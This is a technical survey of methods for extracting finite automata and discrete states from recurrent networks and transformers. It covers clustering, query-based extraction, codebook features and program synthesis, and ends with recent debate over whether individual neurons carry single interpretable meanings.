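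The rounding worked when it was applied during training. Each activation of 0.5 or more became 0.8, and each lower one became 0.2. The weight updates used the slope of the sigmoid, much as Baluja's later networks used the slope of tanh. A network with four hidden units trained on the strings without 000 used six of its 16 possible states, which merged into the correct four. Its states cannot drift, however long the string. Training took about 30% more passes through the data than training without rounding.

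Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, let the network learn where its discrete states should be. They assume that each hidden vector $h$ is one of a few true states $c_i$ plus random noise. Before passing $h$ on, the network replaces it with a weighted average of the true states,

$$\hat h = \sum_i c_i\,P(i \mid h),$$

where $P(i \mid h)$ is the probability that $h$ came from state $i$. Training adjusts the positions $c_i$ together with the weights, and an extra cost encourages unnecessary states to disappear.

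The assumed noise shrinks as the network's errors become rarer, so the replacement gradually becomes rounding to the nearest state. Suppose one hidden unit has two equally likely states, 0.95 and -0.95. An activation of 0.5 becomes 0.42 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.91 when the standard deviation is 0.5.

Das and Mozer compared two versions of this method with three alternatives: no clustering, fixed rounding during training, and clustering after training. They trained ten networks per method on each of the seven Tomita languages and tested them on 3,000 new strings. Both versions made fewer errors than the alternatives. The researchers replaced runs that failed to learn the training strings, so the comparison does not show which method learns most reliably.

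Adding noise during training can have a similar effect without explicit clustering. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function and found that the hidden units moved towards the ends of their range. The hidden vectors then formed clusters, each with one successor per input symbol. This fits the argument about stretching, because the slope of tanh is only 0.02 at an activation of 0.99, so errors from the previous step almost vanish.

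### Extraction by queries

The methods above fix the clusters before it is clear which distinctions matter. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) instead start with the whole hidden space as a single region and divide it only when necessary.

They use L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. It puts two strings in different states only if some continuation leads to different answers. For parity, the empty string belongs to the language and "1" does not, so L\* needs at least two states from the start.

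The network can answer the first kind of question directly. To answer the second, Weiss and colleagues explore the proposed automaton and the divided hidden space side by side. If one region corresponds to two different states of the automaton, some continuation should distinguish them. The algorithm runs the network on the strings that led there, followed by that continuation. There are two possible outcomes:

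- The network disagrees with the automaton on one of the strings. L\* receives that string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton.
- The network agrees with the automaton. The region must then contain hidden vectors that behave differently, so the algorithm splits it with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as it can.

Each such split adds one region, but the first split is coarser and divides the space along about ten units at once to keep the search from stopping too early. The method refines the clusters in response to conflicts that majority voting would hide, and every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's answers. But the method cannot prove that the automaton and the network agree on all strings.

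Weiss and colleagues tested the method on gated recurrent networks, whose units learn how much of their previous activation to keep. It recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in less than two seconds. They also trained nine networks with hidden sizes of 50 to 500 on random ten-state automata. Six of the nine extractions reached the 30-second limit, but eight of the extracted automata still had only 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, the automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

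Dividing each unit's range in two, as Omlin and Giles had done, failed on the same networks. Even 50 hidden units give $2^{50}$ cells. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were usually right on the strings they covered, but this may be because there were so many cells that nearly every hidden vector had its own.

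Extraction also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction found within seconds that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The method could not describe this network with a small automaton. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and classified the training strings little better than chance. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced an automaton that rejected every string.

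#### Later comparisons

K-means does well on small languages. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses it as a baseline on the Tomita languages, with 20 clusters and majority voting, and reports that the exact number of clusters made little difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that clustering methods like k-means are less affected by an increase in hidden units than methods that divide activations into equal intervals.

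*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) tests whether hidden vectors cluster by state across many networks, network types and clustering methods. It also discusses an earlier study that used the true automaton states as labels. In that study, a linear function could predict the state from the hidden vector, but sometimes only after the researchers had grouped several states together. In those cases, even the best clustering would leave some states with two possible successors.

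*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* continues work on the method by extending automaton learning to machines that write an output symbol for each input symbol. It treats each input-output pair as a single symbol.

### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted automaton may be an artefact of the clustering. Two hidden vectors represent the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering groups vectors that are close now, but in a recurrent network nearby vectors may separate later.

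One of his examples is the rule $x \to 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Each step doubles the distance between neighbouring points, so a cell of width 0.01 spreads over the whole range in seven steps, and a cell of width one millionth does so in twenty. Smaller cells only delay the point at which one state has several successors.

He showed that a recurrent network can behave in the same way. He followed 1,000 starting points, all within 0.01 of a common centre, through a network with three hidden units. After seven steps, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs. After fifty, they had spread across the whole region that the network's activity occupies.

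Kolen also argued that an observer's choice of regions determines what kind of machine the observer finds. He considered a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer who records only whether the point is on the left or the right obtains sequences such as rrrlll, with runs of nearly equal length. The sequences from all possible speeds form a language that no finite automaton recognises but that a context-free grammar, the next more powerful type, can describe. With three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a language that requires a still more powerful grammar.

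The argument from the circle is weaker against extraction from a network that accepts or rejects strings. On the circle, the observer invents the output symbols along with the regions, but the network's outputs are fixed. Those outputs alone determine which strings are equivalent and how many states the smallest correct automaton has. Two clusterings that both describe the network correctly must therefore give the same automaton once equivalent states are merged.

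The argument from diverging points is stronger. If nearby hidden vectors keep separating and the network's answers depend on the difference, the network may not be equivalent to any finite automaton, and every clustering will eventually fail. Kolen accepts that this does not matter to an engineer who wants an automaton and will discard the network. It matters if the automaton is supposed to explain the network. Zhou later drew the same distinction for rules.

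### Networks that withstand noise

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the smallest automaton for the task. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook page on discrete-time recurrent networks, states that when the computation is robust, each state of the automaton has its own closed region of hidden space with non-zero volume, and these regions do not overlap.

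The page also gives conditions for a network to behave as a given automaton. The central one is that each symbol must take every point in a state's region into the region for the next state. In the parity network, the two regions can be the activations from 0.441 to 1 and those from -1 to -0.441. A 0 takes the positive region into the range from 0.707 to 0.964, which lies inside the same region, and a 1 takes it into the range from -0.964 to -0.707, which lies inside the negative region. Running the network on sample strings checks this condition only at the points those strings reach.

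A short argument shows why noise forces the number of states to be finite. Suppose noise can shift each activation by any amount up to η at every step, and the network still never makes a mistake. If two strings lead to hidden vectors that differ by less than 2η on every unit, noise could move both to the same vector. From there, every continuation gives the same answer, so the strings must belong to the same state. Strings that belong to different states therefore lead to vectors at least 2η apart on some unit. For $n$ tanh units, there is room for at most

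$$\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\eta} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^n$$

such vectors, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The parity network withstands an η of 0.266, which allows at most four states, and it uses two.

Casey's published proof that noise limits networks to finite automata wrongly assumed that a bounded space can hold only finitely many separate regions, as Maass and Orponen point out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are infinitely many separate regions between 0 and 1. The proof needs the regions to have a minimum size or separation, which 2η provides in the argument above. Casey published a repaired version in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

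Maass and Orponen proved a more general result, which also covers networks that are only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Under very mild conditions on the noise, these too can recognise only regular languages. Conversely, for every regular language there is a network that recognises it without error if the noise stays below some limit.

That limit is essential. Maass and Sontag considered Gaussian noise, which is occasionally large even when its standard deviation is small, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*. A network with such noise can recognise a language only if, for all sufficiently long strings, the last few symbols decide the answer. This excludes parity and even the language of all strings that begin with 0, because the network would have to remember the first symbol indefinitely.

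The result concerns strings of unlimited length, so it does not make parity impractical. If noise independently flips the parity network's state with a probability of one in a million at each symbol, the answer is still right about 99% of the time after 10,000 symbols, but only about 57% after a million.

Casey's theorem answers Kolen's objection only for networks that compute robustly, and training does not ensure that they do. Of the 15 networks that Zeng and colleagues examined, 14 lost their states on long strings. The limit on the number of states is finite but can be too large to be useful in practice. For 50 units and an η of 0.1, it is about $10^{52}$. The theorem also does not guarantee that the regions are compact or far apart, so a clustering method may miss them even when they exist.

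### Tasks that need unboundedly many states

Recognising some languages requires more states than any finite automaton has. Checking whether brackets balance, for example, means keeping track of how many are still open, and that number has no upper limit.

A network can store such a count in a single activation. Suppose a unit starts at 1, each opening bracket halves its activation and each closing bracket doubles it. After $n$ unclosed brackets the activation is $2^{-n}$, so every depth has its own value, but the values get closer together as they approach zero. With a tolerance of 0.1 and strings that reach the depths in increasing order, depths 0, 1 and 2 each get their own cluster, depths 3 to 5 share one, and all greater depths share another. Halving the tolerance gives only one more depth its own cluster.

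Each closing bracket also doubles any error. An error of 0.001 at depth 10 grows to more than 1 by the time the last bracket closes, which is larger than the value the activation should return to. A network with noise in its hidden units can therefore count only to a limited depth, as Maass and Orponen's theorem implies.

*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, shows that recurrent networks can learn to predict languages of this kind and can generalise in ways that no finite automaton does. The networks do this through the path the hidden vector takes, not by settling into a fixed set of regions. An automaton extracted from such a network can be correct only up to some depth.

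Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced brackets nested up to 11 deep, with letters in between. Every automaton that L\* built was correct up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds the automata reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3. K-means with up to 100 clusters did not produce a correct automaton for any depth. The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had classified all its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

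An automaton for brackets up to depth 8 needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for strings that have already failed. The sequence of proposed automata, each with one more level than the last, suggests that the network is counting. This is not apparent from a single automaton in the sequence, which looks like any other small automaton.

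## Discretising activations in large current networks

Current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a vector for each token through many layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block of hidden units, which researchers usually call neurons. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector, known as the residual stream. An MLP block can have thousands of neurons, and their activations have no upper limit.

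### Activations without a common scale

A tanh unit's range has a width of 2, so a tolerance of 0.6 always means 30% of the range. In many current models, a neuron computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the input vector and $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream.

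Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 makes every activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output unchanged. Activations of 0.2 and 0.5, which share a cluster at a tolerance of ε = 0.6, become 2 and 5 and fall into separate clusters. The same ε can therefore give different states for two networks that compute the same function.

One remedy is to set each neuron's tolerance in inverse proportion to the length of its output vector $w$, as in the equal-share formula for tanh units. If $w$ shrinks by a factor of 10 and the activations grow by the same factor to compensate, the tolerance grows with them and the clusters stay the same. In a deep network this is only a rough guide, because later layers process the output further. Scaling the tolerance also doesn't restore the limit of $\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil$ clusters that holds for tanh units. At a tolerance of 0.6, a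 neuron whose activations run from -5 to 50 can have up to 92 clusters, compared with four for a tanh unit.

### Too many joint states to list

A layer of 4,096 neurons with two possible values each has $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, possible joint states. Even if exactly 320 neurons are on at any time, there are about $10^{486}$ combinations. A trillion tokens of text could produce at most $10^{12}$ of them. Nearly every token would probably have its own state, so a table of observed states would be useless for new text.

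Current methods instead learn a dictionary of a few thousand items or more and describe each state by the few items active in it. The number of possible states is still very large, but a person can look up the active items one by one.

The best-known dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few dictionary items. The weights are continuous, so the description is short but not discrete. The rebuilt vector can also be a poor substitute for the original. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

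*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) builds its dictionary from groups of neurons that are active together. Like those of sparse autoencoders, the dictionary's items have continuous strengths, but they worked better for steering the output of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made the dictionary fully discrete. Their codebook is a list of $C$ vectors, called codes. The network replaces each activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codes closest to it in direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

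Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the activation vector is (3, 1). Its similarities to the codes are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. With $k = 1$ the vector becomes (1, 0), and with $k = 2$ it becomes (1.7, 0.7). The vector (30, 10) gives the same results, so the choice of codes does not depend on the scale of the activations. The network therefore loses any information that the scale carried.

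The numbers $k$ and $C$ take the place of the tolerance. RX limits how far an activation can move and lets the number of clusters grow, whereas a codebook fixes the number of codes and doesn't limit the error, because it assigns every vector the $k$ nearest codes, however far away they are.

A codebook that selects $k$ of its $C$ codes can pass on at most $\log_2\binom{C}{k}$ bits, rounded up. With 10,000 codes, this is 14 bits for $k = 1$, 91 for $k = 8$ and 804 for $k = 100$. By comparison, a vector of 1,024 activations stored at 4 bits each holds 4,096 bits.

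#### A task with known states

Tamkin and colleagues first tested codebooks on a random process with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. They wrote the states as two-digit numbers and trained small four-layer transformers to predict the next digit. The table shows how often the networks predicted the right digit and how often the transitions they generated between states were permitted.

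| Codebooks | Codes active ($k$) | Codes available ($C$) | Correct digit | Permitted transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

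Using one code per codebook lowers next-digit accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it reduces the share of permitted transitions by a third. $C$ changes along with $k$ in these runs, so the improvement further down the table is not due to $k$ alone.

The network with one code in every codebook has the most readable internal states. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that responded to a particular state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When they swapped the MLP codes for those of another state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. However, this network does the task much worse than the original, making forbidden transitions more than a third of the time.

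Most of the codes were never used. Of the 10,000 codes in each MLP codebook, between 11 and 1,027 were active by the end of training. Starting with fewer codes still lowered accuracy, so one cannot simply set $C$ to the number of codes the network will end up using.

#### Language models

The larger test used a language model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

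| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Attention codebooks, $k = 64$ | 48.4% |
| Attention codebooks, $k = 8$ | 46.7% |
| MLP codebooks, $k = 100$ | 42.5% |
| MLP codebooks in 16 groups, $k = 64$ each | 48.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model does about as well as a model less than half its size. The grouped MLP codebooks recover most of the loss, but they use 16 × 64 = 1,024 codes per layer for each token. This equals the number of values in the vector they replace, so the description is discrete but no longer short. A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost no accuracy with MLP codebooks at $k = 100$, scoring 59.5% compared with 59.3% without them.

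All these networks were trained together with their codebooks. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained just the attention codes to predict text, accuracy was only 31%. It was 28% when they trained the codes only to match the frozen network's activations, which is the closest equivalent to RX's clustering. Good codebook results therefore apply to the retrained network, and not necessarily to the original.

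### From recurrent networks to programs

Dictionaries shorten the description of a state, and another way to avoid listing states is to find a formula that connects them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this for small recurrent networks with MIPS, a method that produces a Python program. For each of 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, they searched for the smallest network with perfect test accuracy, simplified its weights and looked for structure in its hidden vectors.

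In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden vectors formed four tight clusters. MIPS labelled each cluster with two bits, which turned out to be the output bit and the carry. The resulting program is the addition method taught in schools, in which the carry becomes 1 if at least two of the three bits being added (the two input bits and the previous carry) are 1.

For $b$ bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning $2^b$ labels to $2^b$ clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for four. This growth may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits, which needs eight states, but not that of the last four, which needs sixteen.

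#### Hidden vectors as integers

In other networks, the hidden vectors form a regular grid, or lattice, whose points stand for integers. In one dimension, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS finds the spacing by computing the greatest common divisor of the gaps, using Euclid's method of repeated division with remainder.

Real activations contain noise, so the remainder never reaches exactly zero. MIPS stops when the remainder falls below a threshold $\epsilon_{\mathrm{gcd}}$, which serves as the tolerance. Suppose the last two points are 6.21 and 7.71 instead. The gaps are 1.50, 3.01 and 1.50, and dividing 3.01 by 1.50 leaves 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the procedure stops there and gives a spacing of 1.50. If the threshold is 0.001, it continues to a spacing of 0.01, which fits the points perfectly but requires integers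 in the hundreds.

Michaud and colleagues try thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and choose the one that gives the shortest total description. An integer $Z$ adds $\log(1+Z^2)$ to the length, and an error $r$ in reproducing a point adds $\log(1+(r/0.0001)^2)$. If we count from the first point and use natural logarithms, the total in the example is 24.2 for a spacing of 1.50 and 35.0 for a spacing of 0.01. The criterion therefore selects the coarser lattice, although it fits less well. RX requires the user to set a required accuracy, but this criterion does not.

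To describe a network that keeps a running total, a finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible total. MIPS used a lattice to describe such a network with a single integer and one rule for updating it.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, meaning that its program was right every time. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model when the work appeared, solved 30 from examples but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Because only perfect programs counted, the results don't show how accuracy changes with the number of states.

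Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks, noise put a few vectors at the wrong integer, and one wrong entry was enough to spoil the search for an exact formula. Others, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous variables, so there were no discrete states to find. The largest network needed only 81 hidden dimensions, far fewer than current language models have.

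### Automata from transformers

A recurrent network computes each hidden vector from the previous one. A transformer has no such vector, because attention gives it access to the whole string at every step. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used the activations just before the output layer as the state. A Moore machine is a finite automaton with an output label for each state, in the simplest case "accept" or "reject".

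The query method of Weiss and colleagues, which has been adapted to transformers, divides the activation space only when a region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton. These conflicts determine when to split a region, as a tolerance otherwise would, and nobody has to choose the number of states. But two strings with identical final vectors can have different vectors after the same next symbol, because a transformer computes its next vector from the full string. Close vectors are therefore weaker evidence of a shared state than they are in a recurrent network.

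Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on seven simple languages, three times each, with strings of 32 symbols. For five languages, they recovered the correct automaton every time, in 0.3 seconds or less. For parity, they recovered it in two of three runs, although the transformers had not learned parity for long strings. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the transformers were right 46% of the time, and the extracted automata agreed with them 50% of the time. On average, the automata matched the transformers for only about the first 18 symbols, so the correct parity automaton describes these networks poorly beyond that length.

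The result was the opposite when the transformers were trained only on valid strings. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, their accuracy at the end of the test strings was 0%, but the extracted machines agreed with them 100% of the time. The machines had no state for strings that already contained a 0, which explained the transformers' mistakes. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a common accuracy measure can give such a network a perfect score.

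*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer by a machine with continuous states. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted automaton's states then correspond to those of the intermediate machine rather than to the transformer's own activations.

All these languages are artificial. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports finding only one earlier study that extracted automata from naturally occurring data, namely part-of-speech sequences.

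#### When the states are not discrete

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether clusters of a transformer's activations match states known in advance. The training sequences came from a process that moves at random among four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. The symbol usually reveals the state in the easy version, while the states emit similar symbols in the hard version.

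X grouped activation vectors from small two-layer transformers into four clusters with k-means, so the number of clusters replaced the tolerance. The table shows how far the transition probabilities between clusters were from the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
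| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, a network with random weights did almost as well as a trained one. An extracted automaton can therefore look right because the input already reveals the states, so an untrained network is a useful check for any clustering method.

In the hard version, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, although the trained networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. The best predictor in this task tracks the probability of each hidden state. If the symbols are ambiguous, these probabilities vary continuously, and four clusters are a crude summary of them. X used four clusters throughout, so the results do not show how many would have been enough.

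X also replaced a network's activation vector with a cluster's average, as RX does, and measured the divergence of the output from the true symbol probabilities for that cluster's state. In the easy version, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. The choice of cluster affected the predictions, but even the right cluster's average left a considerable error.

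### Whether single neurons mean something

RX clusters each unit separately and then describes the inputs that produce each discrete value. This is useful only if those inputs have something in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term polysemanticity for neurons that respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. For a polysemantic neuron, the rule for one discrete value would be a long list of unrelated alternatives.

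Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still describe polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, as widespread in language models.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original examples, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

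Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends its role to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call them unrelated.

Counting poles separately suits clustering because positive and negative activations normally receive different discrete values. But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Weak activations bring in looser associations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. RX has to assign these activations to a cluster too.

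Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels.

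That neuron is easy to interpret from its output but not from its inputs, and RX needs both. Shone and Dunlap's result supports the rules from discrete values to classes, but the rules from inputs to discrete values would still need separate conditions for password tools and the Gospels to describe the John neuron.

The two sides may also each be partly right, about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise from interference between concepts. If so, clustering the activations of single units makes more sense in the MLP blocks than in the residual stream.

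#### How many neurons a state needs

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a description of one state could be too long to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some groups of neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by 2.9%. This left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those groups active in each layer, plus a shared group that is always on.

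inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A table of 286,000 active neurons for a single token explains little.

Keeping only the neurons that matter for a particular answer shortens the list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders, and trace which neurons influence a given output. This explains one answer rather than tabulating all of them.

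#### Levels within a neuron

Neither Cammarata's result nor Shone and Dunlap's shows that a neuron's activations fall into a few discrete levels. A neuron can have a single meaning while the strength of its activation indicates degree. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, so a stronger activation adds more of that vector.

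The amount of activation can matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron in the last layer raises a word's score by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and nothing else changes. An activation of 2 multiplies the odds of that word by $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and an activation of 6 multiplies them by $e^3 \approx 20$. If clustering replaces both activations with their average of 4, the factor becomes 7.4 in each case, so the predictions change even though the neuron's meaning stays the same.

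The experiment by Tigges and colleagues comes closer to a test, because it shows that the model works almost as well without its weak activations. That supports one boundary, between "off" and "on". But the experiment kept the exact values of the strong activations, so it doesn't show how coarsely one could round them.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure how distinct a neuron's activation distributions are for different concepts. A high score could mean that the neuron has a separate activation level for each concept, which clustering with a tolerance could pick out. It could also come from broad, overlapping distributions.

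A more direct test would be to apply RX's accuracy check by clustering each neuron's strong activations, replacing them with their cluster averages, and measuring how much the loss rises as the number of clusters falls. If two or three levels per neuron were enough, each neuron would have only a few discrete values, as in the networks of the 1990s, but just as many neurons would be active.
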